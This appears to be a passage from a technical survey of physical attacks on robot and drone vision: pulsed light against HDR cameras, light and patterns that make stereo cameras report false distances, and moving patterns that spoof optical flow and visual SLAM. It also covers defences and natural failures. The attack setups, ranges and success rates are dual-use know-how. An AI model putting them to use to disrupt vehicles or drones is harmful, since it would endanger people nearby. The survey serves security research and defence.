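Liu and colleagues also attacked a small ground robot programmed to stop at stop signs, and report an average success rate above 80%. The robot's own software decided whether to stop, so this test is closer to a real failure than detection scores are. However, Liu and colleagues do not give the robot's speed or its distance from the laser, and a robot with one simple rule has no other evidence to correct a false detection.

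Software for detecting adversarial patches flagged at least 99% of the activated patches but fewer than 5% of the inactive ones. A search of the area with such software before the attack would therefore probably miss the patch. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate in digital tests from 94.4% to 41.6%, but it also lowered the detector's normal accuracy score from 45.4 to 34.5.

### Merging exposures with different light

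Temporal HDR fusion requires steady light across several exposures. The camera takes a short exposure to preserve bright areas and one or more longer exposures to record dark areas. Software aligns the exposures, divides each reading by its exposure time to make the readings comparable, and calculates a weighted average for each point. Saturated or very dark readings usually get little weight. Tone mapping then compresses the result into the brightness range of an ordinary image. Some cameras merge the exposures directly, without first estimating the scene's brightness.

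LED lamps can also disturb this process. One commercial sensor uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms. Suppose a traffic light pulses 100 times per second and is lit for 2 ms of each 10 ms cycle. The longest exposure always includes several pulses, but the shortest misses the light completely 72% of the time. The software then has to merge an image in which the light is on with one in which it is off.

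In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) present FLASH, an attack that directs pulsed light at a camera so that some exposures receive more of it than others. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera, but not access to it, knowledge of its software or exact synchronization. Longer exposures are more likely to coincide with a pulse, but any exposure can be affected.

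### Why added light can darken a picture

Domeke and colleagues describe several ways extra light could produce a darker image, one of which involves the weighted average. Suppose a dark area has a true brightness of 2, and three equally weighted exposures all measure it correctly. If a pulse adds 40 to one measurement, the average becomes (2 + 2 + 42) / 3, or about 15. Tone mapping may then darken the whole image to suit a scene that seems almost eight times as bright. An area the pulse did not reach still has a brightness of 2 before tone mapping, so it comes out much too dark.

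Saturation can have a similar result. If a pulse saturates the long exposure, the software may discard that exposure and rely on the shorter ones. For a pixel in a dark area that collects 128 electrons in the long exposure and 16 in the next longest, the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square root of the count, falls from about 11 to 4. If the software cannot recover the lost detail, the area turns dark or loses contrast.

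Automatic exposure is another possible explanation, and it does not require HDR. If the camera measures the scene during a pulse, it may shorten the next exposures, and any frame captured between pulses will then be too dark. Researchers cannot access the separate exposures in commercial cameras, so they cannot easily distinguish between these causes by testing the final images.

### FLASH on eight cameras

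Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the light source 2 m away. They compared FLASH with three controls: no added light, continuous light of the same measured intensity, and flashes at random frequencies. These controls help separate the effect of the timing from that of a bright lamp. They tested an eighth camera, part of a comma 3X driver-assistance device, outdoors.

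The table shows the share of frames with extreme darkening, meaning they were at least 80% darker than the matching frames in the control recording.

| Camera | Compared with continuous light | Compared with random flashes | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Dark frames among brighter ones |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Darkening of the whole picture |
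| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | Brightening, with some dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% | Brightening |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Brightening compared with continuous light |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0.0% | 0.0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

The iPhone's median frame was brighter under FLASH than in either control, although half of its frames were far darker than those under continuous light. For a robot, the order of the dark frames matters as much as their number. An object tracker might keep working if every second frame were dark, but not if the picture stayed dark for several seconds.

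These percentages also depend on the control, continuous light, which made the dim room look much brighter. A frame could therefore be 80% darker than the control and still resemble the room without added light. This is roughly what happened with the Wyze camera. Its median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 under continuous light, 81.5 under random flashes and 9.0 under FLASH. FLASH thus left the typical picture about 20% darker than it was without added light, a much smaller change than the term "extreme darkening" suggests. The result is still striking because continuous light and random flashes made the picture at least six times brighter.

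The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamps in all ten FLASH trials, but in none of the ten trials with each of the other kinds of light. This is good evidence that timing affected the camera's behaviour, but does not prove that FLASH made the scene look darker than it was, because a camera in a dim room might switch on its lamps anyway.

### Was HDR fusion the cause?

The camera without HDR is the best check on this interpretation. Of its frames, 27.0% lost at least half their brightness compared with continuous light, and 30.3% did compared with random flashes. Pulsed light can therefore darken a picture substantially without HDR fusion. Extreme darkening was much rarer on this camera than on the iPhone and the Wyze, which is consistent with HDR making the problem worse. But four other cameras had no extremely dark frames relative to continuous light. The cameras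 also differ in sensors, exposure control and image processing, so a fairer test would run the same camera with HDR fusion on and off.

The cameras responded much less in room light. The iPhone's median brightness rose by about 60 units in complete darkness, but fell by only 6 units in dim indoor lighting (27 lux) and by less than 5 at 239 lux, which is closer to a normally lit room. On the Raspberry Pi Module 3, the change shrank from 6 units to almost nothing. These tests recorded median brightness, not the share of dark frames, so a few dark frames could have remained. In the team's simulation, daytime changes stayed below about 8% even at the closest distance. Robots that work at night or in unlit buildings therefore have more reason for concern than a drone flying in daylight.

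The comma 3X, running the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, was tested in a parked car with the light source 3 m directly in front of the camera. In 23.0% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the light, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by as much as 90.8%. In the median frame, however, the cone's area was more than three times as bright as without the light. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian also became brighter, with glare and flare around the light, and neither showed severe darkening.

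openpilot's display changed as well. It showed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when one of the test objects was present. Under FLASH it showed neither. The team could not see what the software had detected or planned, and a parked car cannot demonstrate a failure to brake or steer. This test also had no continuous-light control, so a steady lamp at the same distance might have removed the path too. A dark horizontal band appeared in some of the images. Since a rolling shutter can produce such bands under pulsed light, they are weak evidence for a fault in HDR fusion.

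FLASH shows that some cameras respond very differently to pulsed light than to steady light of the same intensity. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from HDR fusion. Domeke and colleagues did not show a loss of vehicle control, and leave tests with radar, LiDAR and complete driving systems to future work.

### Rejecting an inconsistent exposure

Domeke and colleagues propose that an HDR camera compare the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference before merging the exposures. If one exposure differs too much, the software leaves it out or gives it almost no weight, and builds the picture from the others. The robot still receives an image, whereas discarding the whole frame would leave a gap.

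In the team's test, this method found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. But the test used synthetic sets of three exposures made from simulated night scenes, and the corruption was always in the long exposure. The results therefore don't show how the method would perform if a pulse affected the short exposure or two exposures at once, or if an attacker kept the added light just below the threshold.

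Rejecting the long exposure also removes the best information about dark areas, which a robot needs most at night. Ordinary events, such as a lamp switching on, could also trigger the rejection. The unoptimized program added about 109 ms per image, which is longer than three frames at 30 frames per second. A faster version inside the camera might avoid this delay, but the camera manufacturer would have to build it, because most commercial cameras don't pass the separate exposures to the robot's computer.

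### Randomized timing

Randomly shifting the start of each frame or exposure by a small amount would make it harder for regular pulses to affect the same exposure every time. Domeke and colleagues suggest this approach for HDR cameras but did not test it. Some pulses would still coincide with an exposure by chance, so the disturbance would probably become less regular but not disappear. Irregular timing could also cause problems for visual-inertial odometry, which has to match each image with motion readings from the same moment. The camera would at least need to report the exact time of every frame.

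To counter rolling-shutter attacks, Liu and colleagues propose reading the rows in random order or starting each frame at a random row. Random order would scatter a stripe across the whole picture and destroy its pattern. A random starting row would only move the stripe, which might defeat a carefully placed attack such as L-HAWK but would do little against stripes that hide objects wherever they fall. Guo and colleagues also suggest shuffling the rows, but neither team tested its ideas against an attack.

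On a moving robot, reading rows in random order can give objects a jagged outline, which could itself confuse a detector. A normal rolling shutter records neighbouring rows at almost the same moment, so a moving object looks slanted. In random order, neighbouring rows on the sensor in the earlier example could be recorded up to 16 ms apart. An object crossing the picture at 1,000 pixels per second would shift by up to 16 pixels between them.

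### Different shutters and sensors

A global shutter exposes all rows at the same time, so changing light cannot affect only some rows. Köhler and colleagues tried their attack on one such camera and could not produce stripes. This is the only protection discussed here that researchers tested with a real light source and a real camera, although one model is a small sample. A bright pulse can still blind a global-shutter camera or change the brightness of whole frames. Global shutters also tend to cost more because the sensor must store every pixel's charge until it is read out.

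A global shutter alone would not solve the problem with temporal HDR fusion, because the light can still change between successive exposures. Some sensors avoid this by capturing the whole brightness range at once, for instance with a more sensitive and a less sensitive light detector in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to carry over directly to such sensors, but they did not test any. These sensors may still read their rows in sequence, which would leave stripes possible. To protect a robot from both problems, its developers would have to combine a global shutter with single-shot HDR and test the complete camera under pulsed light.

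## False distances from stereo and depth cameras

A stereo camera can report a wrong distance even when both of its images are sharp and correctly exposed, because a wrong match between the images can place an object several metres from its real position.

### From disparity to distance

Suppose two identical cameras face the same way, a distance b apart. A point lies at distance z in front of them and x to the right of the left camera. By similar triangles, the point appears f x / z pixels from the centre of the left image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Its sideways distance from the right camera is only x − b, so it appears f (x − b) / z pixels from the centre of the right image. The disparity d is the difference between these positions:

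d = f x / z − f (x − b) / z = f b / z

Solving for the distance gives:

z = f b / d

With f = 400 pixels and b = 0.1 m, the distance in metres is 40 divided by the disparity. A disparity of 4 pixels therefore means 10 m, and an error of one pixel would change this to 8 m or 13.3 m. At 2 m, where the disparity is 20 pixels, the same error changes the distance by only about 10 cm. Placing the cameras farther apart reduces the error, but a small drone has little room to do this.

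Stereo matching can be off by several pixels even without an attacker. *Active Stereo in the Wild through Virtual Pattern Projection* (2024) reports how often matching software got the disparity wrong by more than 3 pixels on DSEC, a public collection of driving recordings. The conventional program rSGM was wrong by that much at 3.5% of points by day, 6.4% in the afternoon and 8.9% at night. For one version of the neural network RAFT-Stereo, the rates were 3.3%, 4.6% and 9.2%. On the example camera, a 3-pixel error would make an object 10 m away appear to be 5.7 m or 40 m away.

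### How a match slips by one stripe

To find a match, conventional software takes a small block of pixels from the left image and compares it with blocks along the same row of the right image. Usually one block fits much better than the rest. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 16 pixels, the software finds a good match every 16 pixels along the row.

If the match slips by one stripe, the disparity in the example rises from 4 to 20 pixels, and an object 10 m away appears at 2 m. A slip in the other direction makes an object 2 m away appear at 10 m, which is more dangerous for a moving robot because it may not brake in time.

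Such patterns are common. At 10 m, 16 pixels on the example camera correspond to 40 cm, so a row of posts or narrow windows spaced 40 cm apart could cause the slip. Many programs try to remove errors by favouring distances that agree with those of neighbouring points. This works for isolated mistakes, but if the match slips by one stripe across the whole patterned surface, neighbouring points all agree on the wrong distance.

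### DoubleStar and false obstacles made of light

*DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attack on the stereo cameras that drones and ground robots use to avoid obstacles. Two bright lights shine at the robot from different positions, so that one is more prominent in the left camera's image and the other in the right camera's. The software matches the two bright spots as one object, and the resulting disparity has little to do with the distance to either light. On the example camera, a disparity of 40 pixels would produce a false obstacle at 1 m.

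Lens flare can also produce a false match. Each light creates a greenish ghost on the opposite side of the image centre, and the software may match the ghost in one image with the ghost in the other. At night, this happened even when both lights were outside the camera's field of view. By day, the ghosts usually had no effect, probably because the automatic exposure darkened the picture until they were too faint to match.

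The attack is black-box and does not require access to the robot's images. Zhou and colleagues tested it on two depth cameras, the ZED and the Intel RealSense D415, and on a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 drone. They also ran three neural networks on stereo images recorded during the attack. The bright spots misled all three, and the ghosts misled two. The third, AANet, may have smoothed the ghosts away.

Zhou and colleagues report a maximum range of 15 m at night and 8 m by day. However, they counted an attack on the drone as successful only if the false obstacle appeared less than 6 m away, the distance at which the drone's obstacle avoidance reacts. By this standard, the night range was 13 m. From 15 m, the lights could only make a near object seem far away, with a reading of 16 m. The daytime tests were done at about 4,000 lux, typical of an overcast day. The attack could fail in stronger light,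 so the 8 m range probably does not apply in full sunshine.

The attacker also had little control over the false distance. One arrangement of the lights, 5 m from the drone at night, produced readings from 0.5 to 16 m. This matters less if the attacker only wants to stop the drone, because any reading below 6 m will stop it.

The team then attacked the drone in flight. These tests were closed-loop, meaning that the robot acts on its images and its actions change what it sees next. From 7 m away, the lights made the drone stop and hover even though the pilot kept pushing the control stick forward. When the drone was set to follow a person and steer around obstacles by itself, it drifted off its path. The team could also make it shake by moving the false obstacle from side to side.

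The attack worked in rain, snow and wind, but the drone flew at only 1 m/s and 2 to 3 m above the ground. Zhou and colleagues expect it to fail more often against fast or high-flying drones, which are harder to follow with a light. They showed finer control of the flight path only in simulation, by inserting false distances into the simulated drone's data. One possible aim of the attack was to crash the drone into a real object, but in the real flights the drone only stopped, drifted or shook.

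Polarizing film on the lens did not stop the attack. Zhou and colleagues also suggest checking for saturated pixels. A robot could then treat the distance at those pixels as unknown, but the sun and ordinary headlights would often trigger the check too.

### Attacks with scratches, patches and textures

Later studies found that an attacker does not need two lights. He and colleagues scratched the cover over one lens of a stereo camera, and the camera then measured a continuous surface about 2 m away where the real surface was 21 m away.

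Other researchers have used adversarial patches, which need no light source of their own. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that computed textures repeated side by side worked well when added to images digitally but poorly as physical patches. Regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective. With the gaps, the patches misled two neural networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and a RealSense camera.

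*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) presents PatchHunter, which builds patches from repeated blocks instead of calculating each pixel separately. In low light, its patches produced an error above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the error from patches calculated pixel by pixel stayed close to 0. This is probably because noise in a dark image hides fine details but not large blocks.

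A flat patch also looks different from each viewing angle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a texture that covers the whole object. The texture made stereo models give the object the same depth as its background. Hiding an object this way could be more dangerous than creating a false obstacle, since the robot would have no reason to slow down.

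### Simple stripes and checkerboards

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) describes how plain repeating patterns can give an attacker fine control over the measured distance of a real obstacle. The paper was written for ACM CCS 2026, a computer security conference in The Hague in November 2026.

The team tested a wide range of systems:

| Type | Systems tested |
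|---|---|
| Conventional matching programs | BM, SGBM |
| Neural networks | PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo, UniMatch |
| Model that combines stereo images with LiDAR | SGM-DDC |
| Commercial stereo cameras | ZED2, Intel RealSense D435 |

The weakness appeared across the sensors, conventional programs and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). On the ZED2 camera, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. The D435's global shutter does not protect it against physical stripes in the scene.

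For the vehicle trial, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that sudden braking could endanger the vehicles behind, and that a drone or ground robot could manoeuvre suddenly or collide with something. But the real trial tested only false braking, not whether a car would hit an obstacle that seemed farther away than it was.

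These results appear to conflict with those of Xing and colleagues, who found that simply repeated textures made poor physical patches. The reason may be that bold black and white shapes survive blur and noise better than computed textures do. An attacker with a projector can also adjust the pattern to the scene, which is impossible with a printed patch.

### Why the error occurs without an attacker

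Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration, which are part of every stereo camera's normal operation. As a simplified example of how sampling can favour a wrong match, suppose the correct disparity is 4.5 pixels and a pattern repeats every 15.5 pixels. A program that tries only whole pixels is half a pixel off at both 4 and 5, but the wrong match, one stripe further along, lies at exactly 20 pixels and fits perfectly. The program therefore chooses the wrong match, although neither camera is faulty and nobody has interfered.

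Calibration can have a similar effect. Each lens distorts a picture slightly differently, so software first adjusts both images until matching points lie on the same row. This requires estimating values between the original pixels, which introduces small differences between the images. These differences are harmless on most surfaces, but when several matches are almost equally good, they can determine which one the software chooses.

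Neural networks compare the images differently but still have to distinguish between similar stripes. PSMNet, for example, calculates a weighted average of the possible disparities. If it gave equal weight to 4 and 20 pixels, the average would be 12 pixels, which corresponds to 3.3 m on the example camera. This is neither the correct distance nor the distance of the slipped match.

A robot could thus misjudge its distance from a striped fence during ordinary work, so developers have reason to fix the problem even if they think an attack is unlikely. Recordings of fences, railings and regularly spaced objects would make realistic tests.

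### Rejecting doubtful matches

Existing defences did not work against the repeated patterns, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed their own. Their method detects and suppresses false distances while the camera is running, using similarity scores that measure how well two parts of the images match. In conventional programs, added software recognizes repeated patterns and prevents the selection of a wrong distance. For neural networks, the team changed the models so that they respond differently to such patterns. The team tested the method in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors.

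Unlike with adversarial training, developers do not have to anticipate every pattern. Rampazzi describes this as fixing the root cause instead of adding more data. However, suppressing a false distance does not always reveal the correct one. If the software leaves a gap in the depth map, a drone that treats the gap as an obstacle may stop in front of every fence, while one that treats it as free space may hit the fence. An attacker could also use a pattern just to create such a gap.

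A third camera could help find the correct distance. Suppose it forms a second pair with a spacing of 0.15 m instead of 0.1 m. For the object at 10 m, the correct disparity in this pair is 6 pixels, and a slip of one stripe makes it 22. The second pair's false distance is then 2.7 m, while the first pair's is 2 m. Only the correct matches give the same distance in both pairs, 10 m. A moving robot can make a similar comparison between images taken from different places if it knows how far it has moved and the object has stayed still.

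### Depth cameras that emit infrared light

Some depth cameras project their own infrared light, which helps them measure distance to plain walls and in the dark. These cameras use the light in different ways, so sunlight and other light sources affect them differently.

| Type of camera | How it measures distance | In strong sunlight | Near other infrared devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo with infrared projector | Compares two images; projected dots add detail to plain surfaces | The dots fade, but the camera can still match visible detail | Extra dots usually do little harm |
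| Structured light | Compares one image with the known pattern from its projector | The pattern fades, and there is no second image to use instead | It may mistake another device's pattern for its own |
| Time of flight | Measures how long light takes to return | The measurement becomes noisier, and pixels may saturate | Light with similar timing can shift the distance |

Intel's RealSense D400 cameras combine stereo with a projector that casts infrared dots on the scene. Dorodnicov, Grunnet-Jepsen and colleagues explain in their paper on these cameras, *High-Dynamic Range with Stereoscopic Depth Cameras*, that the intensity of the dots falls with the square of the distance. A dot at 5 m is therefore 100 times weaker than one at 0.5 m. The sensor distinguishes 1,024 brightness levels, so if the near dot just reaches the top of this range, the far one reaches only about level 10.

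Sunlight makes the dots even fainter relative to their surroundings because it contains infrared light. It also forces the camera to use shorter exposures. Dorodnicov and colleagues recommend exposures of 5 to 30 ms for many indoor scenes and usually much less than 1 ms outdoors. At 0.5 ms, the camera collects a twentieth of the light from each dot that it would collect at 10 ms.

In the test images, the camera gave wrong distances or none for an overexposed white wall and an underexposed television screen. In a scene partly in sunlight and partly in shade, automatic exposure adjusted to the shade, so the sunlit part saturated and had streaks of false depth. To remedy this, the camera can measure depth with a long and a short exposure in turn and merge the results, which gave more valid points and more accurate distances in a laboratory test.

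Like temporal HDR fusion, this method can go wrong if the scene or the lighting changes between exposures. Its output also lags by two frames, or about 33 ms at 60 frames per second, which matters more for a robot that walks or flies than for one standing still.

The RealSense D415's infrared projector did not protect it against DoubleStar. Zhou and colleagues attacked the camera indoors and outdoors, with its infrared system off and then on, and the false obstacle appeared every time. Cameras in this series calculate depth from the left and right images, and the projected dots only add detail to those images, so strong light can corrupt the whole measurement. Zhou and colleagues present the result as evidence that the attack can defeat sensor fusion, but the test does not show whether it would work against a system with an independent sensor such as LiDAR, and they acknowledge that it might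 fail there.

A structured-light camera uses the same geometry as a stereo camera, but a projector replaces one of the two cameras. It projects a known pattern and calculates distance from how far the pattern shifts in the image. Designers avoid patterns that repeat at short intervals because the camera could match the wrong repeat, as a stereo camera can on a striped fence.

Time-of-flight cameras do not match images at all. They calculate distance from the travel time t and the speed of light c:

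z = c t / 2

A time-of-flight camera measures distance by timing reflected light. Light takes about 6.7 nanoseconds to travel 1 m and back, so a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. Stripes on a fence cannot cause a false match, as they can with stereo cameras, because the camera doesn't match points between two images. However, a shiny corner can reflect the light along a longer path and make a surface seem farther away.

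Many of these cameras send out light whose brightness rises and falls regularly, and calculate distance from how far the returning wave has shifted. Because the shift repeats after each full wave, a camera using 20 million waves per second can't distinguish distances 7.5 m apart, so a wall at 9 m can appear at 1.5 m. Cameras can largely avoid this by combining measurements at several frequencies.

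Steady sunlight doesn't flicker like the time-of-flight camera's own light, so the camera can subtract it, but the noise it adds remains. If a pixel collects 100 electrons from the camera's own light, random variation is about 10 electrons. With 2,400 more electrons from sunlight, the variation rises to about 50. The signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the measured distance may jump from frame to frame. Light from another time-of-flight camera is harder to remove if it flickers at nearly the same frequency, because it looks like part of the returning signal. Several robots of the same model working in one room could interfere with each other this way unless their cameras take turns or use different timing.

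## False motion and false target distance in drones

A drone needs to know how it is moving as well as how far away obstacles are. Outdoors it can track its motion by satellite positioning, but indoors and under bridges it often depends on its cameras. If the images appear to show movement that is not happening, the drone will move to correct it. Drones that follow people have a related weakness, because many of them estimate a person's distance from the person's apparent size in the image.

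### How a downward camera holds position

Many small drones have an optical flow sensor on the underside, a small camera with a chip that measures how the picture shifts between frames. *BatMobility* (2023) describes it as the most common and cheapest way for small drones to stabilize themselves without satellite positioning.

When the drone slides to the right, the ground appears to move to the left. The sensor measures this movement as an angle per second, and multiplying it by the height gives the speed:

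speed = height × flow

At a height of 2 m, a flow of 0.2 radians per second corresponds to a drift of 0.4 m/s. The controller tilts the drone against the drift until the flow returns to zero. Tilting also shifts the picture, so the software subtracts the rotation measured by the gyroscope before calculating the drift. If the drone is at 2 m but its height sensor reads 4 m, the software calculates a drift of 0.8 m/s from the same flow, and the controller corrects too strongly.

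To measure the flow, the software compares the brightness of the pixels in two frames. The usual starting point is this equation:

Ix Δx + Iy Δy + It = 0

Ix and Iy are the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, and the term It is the change in brightness at the same pixel between the two frames. Δx and Δy are the shift the software has to calculate. One pixel provides only one equation for these two unknowns, so the widely used Lucas-Kanade method assumes that neighbouring pixels move together and finds the shift that best fits all of them.

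On a plain floor, Ix and Iy are close to zero, so almost any shift fits and the result is mostly noise. Changing light causes a different error, because the equation assumes that each point on the ground keeps the same brightness between frames. Suppose brightness rises by 10 units per pixel towards the right, and every pixel then becomes 5 units brighter. The equation gives a shift of half a pixel to the left, even if only the lighting changed.

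### Moving light on the ground

Suppose a drone hovers still at 2 m while a projected pattern slides to the right across the floor at 0.4 m/s. The camera records a flow of 0.2 radians per second, the same as if the drone were drifting left at 0.4 m/s. The controller moves the drone to the right to compensate, and the flow reaches zero only when the drone keeps pace with the pattern. After 10 seconds, the drone is about 4 m from where it should be, although its sensor readings indicate that it is holding position.

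If the pattern covers only part of the view, the result depends on how the software combines the moving pattern with the stationary floor. If the software takes a simple average and the pattern contains half of the visible detail, the drone would follow at half the pattern's speed. Height also matters because it changes how much of the view the pattern fills. A camera with a 60° field of view covers a patch of ground about 2.3 m wide from 2 m up, and 11.5 m wide from 10 m up. A 2 m by 2 m pattern would fill three quarters of the first view but only 3% of the second.

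Davidson, Wu and colleagues used this effect to control drones in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016). They attacked the Lucas-Kanade method in simulation and then on two consumer drones that are now more than a decade old, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. Zhou and colleagues credit them with the first continuous control of a drone through its sensors, from up to 3 m away and in loiter mode, in which the drone holds its position in the air. *SoK*, a 2019 survey of drone security, also describes the target as a flying drone.

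Davidson and colleagues proposed RANSAC, a method for ignoring measurements that disagree with the rest, as a defence. It calculates the drone's movement from a few randomly chosen points, counts how many other points agree, repeats this many times, and uses the movement with the most agreement. This works well against a small pattern. But if 60 of 100 points lie on the pattern, RANSAC rejects the 40 correct ones and the drone follows the pattern at the pattern's full speed. With a simple average, it would follow at 60% of that speed. They also proposed a weighted version, which is more robust.

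### The 2026 infrared attack

Newer software often estimates flow with neural networks. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on two of them, RAFT and PWC-Net. The team attached infrared lights to a plastic plate and moved it along a track in front of a camera. The lights changed from frame to frame, so the plate's brightness was no longer constant. This was meant to hide the moving plate, whereas the 2016 attack created false motion.

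You and colleagues measured success with a score that approaches 1 when the network reports no movement at all. With RAFT, the score rose from about 0.82 without the attack to about 0.92 with it. The score without the attack was already high, probably because most of the picture was stationary background, so the attack had less effect than a score of 0.92 suggests. The attack weakened as the plate moved faster, with the score falling from 0.93 at 6 cm/s to 0.84 at 33 cm/s. The lower score is barely above the one measured without the attack, although the speeds in the two tests may have differed. Bright surroundings also made the attack harder.

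The camera was 30 to 120 cm from the plate, and the team did not use a drone. If the same effect occurred in a drone's downward camera, the sensor would measure too little movement and the drone would not correct a real drift, such as one caused by wind. For this to happen, the lights would probably have to cover much of the ground in view, and the camera would have to be sensitive to infrared. Many optical flow sensors also use simpler methods than these networks, so the result is only weak evidence of a danger to drones in flight.

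### Attacks on visual odometry and mapping

An optical flow sensor measures speed, but a drone that flies a route also has to know where it is. Visual odometry estimates the drone's position by finding the same details in successive images, calculating how the camera moved between images and adding up the movements. The errors add up too, so an error of 1 mm per frame, always in the same direction, grows to 1.8 m after a minute at 30 frames per second. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) also builds a map, and corrects the position estimate when the camera returns to a place already on the map.

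A false image can keep affecting a drone after it leaves the camera's view, because the error stays in the estimated position and perhaps in the map. Nemcovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, point out that navigation systems often calculate their heading from this estimate. They placed adversarial patches at fixed positions in simulated and real scenes. Unlike some earlier attacks on single images, these patches had to work over a sequence of images from different angles. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that Nemcovsky's patches severely affected the software's estimate of the distance travelled.

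Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, hid repeated black and white dots in advertising posters. The dots are easy to detect but look alike, so the software matches a dot in one frame with a different dot in the next. Striped fences cause the same kind of mistake in stereo cameras, but here the two images come from different moments. In a preliminary test with a real vehicle, the software matched details outside the pattern correctly but failed inside it, even though it used RANSAC.

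The posters produced localization errors of up to 713% in tests that included vehicles, robots and public datasets. The attacker has to know which mapping software the robot uses and adapts the pattern using images of the place, but these images don't have to come from the robot. Chen and colleagues also developed a defence that checks each frame for unusual textures and selects the more reliable details for navigation. It might have difficulty where ordinary surfaces, such as tiles or brickwork, also have repeating patterns.

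A moving pattern gives the attacker more control over the direction of the error. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025), a fixed camera faced a screen showing an irregular black and white pattern that moved steadily in one direction. After 30 seconds, the mapping program ORB-SLAM3 placed the stationary camera up to 252 m from its starting point. The error was large in both daylight and darkness. With a moving checkerboard, the program did not start, because it found no usable corners.

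The screen was only 0.8 to 1.3 m from the camera and filled much of its view. In a matching simulation, the program often lost track of the camera's position when the screen filled less than about half of the view, though a drone could at least respond to this loss of tracking.

Ebine and colleagues then simulated a complete flight through a warehouse towards a screen up to 12 m wide. The drone was supposed to fly at a height of 3 m, but it deviated from that height by about 70 m and crashed. The simulated drone could accelerate separately in each direction, so it did not have to tilt as a real one does. The attacker also had to know the route. Ebine and colleagues suggest adding LiDAR or motion sensors and ignoring objects that move uniformly, but a drone flying past a plain wall might then ignore the wall.

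In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori also used a patch with moving content and found serious errors in visual odometry. Few of these attacks involved a real drone in flight, as the table shows.

| Study | What the attack misled | Where the team tested it | Real drone in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, 2016 | Position holding | Simulation and two consumer drones | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Visual mapping | Vehicles, ground robots and datasets | No |
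| Ebine and colleagues, 2025 | Visual mapping | Fixed real camera; flight in simulation | No |
| Zhang and Mori, 2025 | Visual odometry | Simulation | No |
| You and colleagues, 2026 | Optical flow networks | Laboratory track | No |

### Water, plain ground and shadows

Drones can make the same errors without an attacker. The surface of a river moves over the ground much like a projected pattern. If the water flows at 0.5 m/s and fills the view, a drone that relies only on optical flow to hold its position will drift downstream with it, moving 30 m in a minute. Calm water may offer hardly any detail to track, or may reflect clouds that move independently of the drone.

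The shadows of trees and vehicles also move across the ground. A drone's own shadow causes a subtler error. When the sun or a lamp is directly overhead, the shadow moves with the drone and stays in the same place in the picture. The shadow's edge therefore shows no drift, and the software may underestimate the drone's speed.

The best documented failure over ground with few visible details is the 72nd and last flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, on 18 January 2024. The helicopter was flying over steep sand ripples, but its navigation software had been adequate for the flat, pebbly ground of its first flights. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes how Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and began its descent 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough details to track. By 32 seconds,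 the helicopter was on the ground.

Photographs indicate that Ingenuity was moving sideways at high speed when it landed. Most likely, it hit a slope hard and tipped, and the sudden movement snapped all four rotor blades. The investigators had no eyewitnesses or flight recorder, and several explanations fit the data. SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, a former chief pilot of the helicopter, named visually bland terrain as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

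Motion sensors can replace the camera only briefly, because their errors grow quickly. As an illustration, an error of 0.1 m/s² in measured acceleration leads to a position error of 5 cm after one second, but 7 m after 12 seconds, when the speed estimate is also wrong by 1.2 m/s. This is why a few seconds without usable images can spoil a landing.

In *Not Losing Your Way*, D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026) had a drone create visual landmarks when its visual-inertial odometry was likely to become unreliable. The drone dropped markers on the ground or marked walls by touching them. In corridor experiments, this reduced the position error by about 35%. In 900 simulated runs, flying more slowly and adding marks were both associated with fewer complete failures. However, an external tracking system controlled the corridor flights, so the experiments don't show that the drone could have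 flown safely using its own improved estimate. The experiments also included only five runs per configuration, and an inspection drone can't leave marks everywhere.

### Following a person by apparent size

Many drones can follow a person and keep a constant distance. The user selects the person in the picture, and a tracker then draws a box around the same person in every new frame. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre, and moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. The height of the box in pixels is:

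p = f s / d

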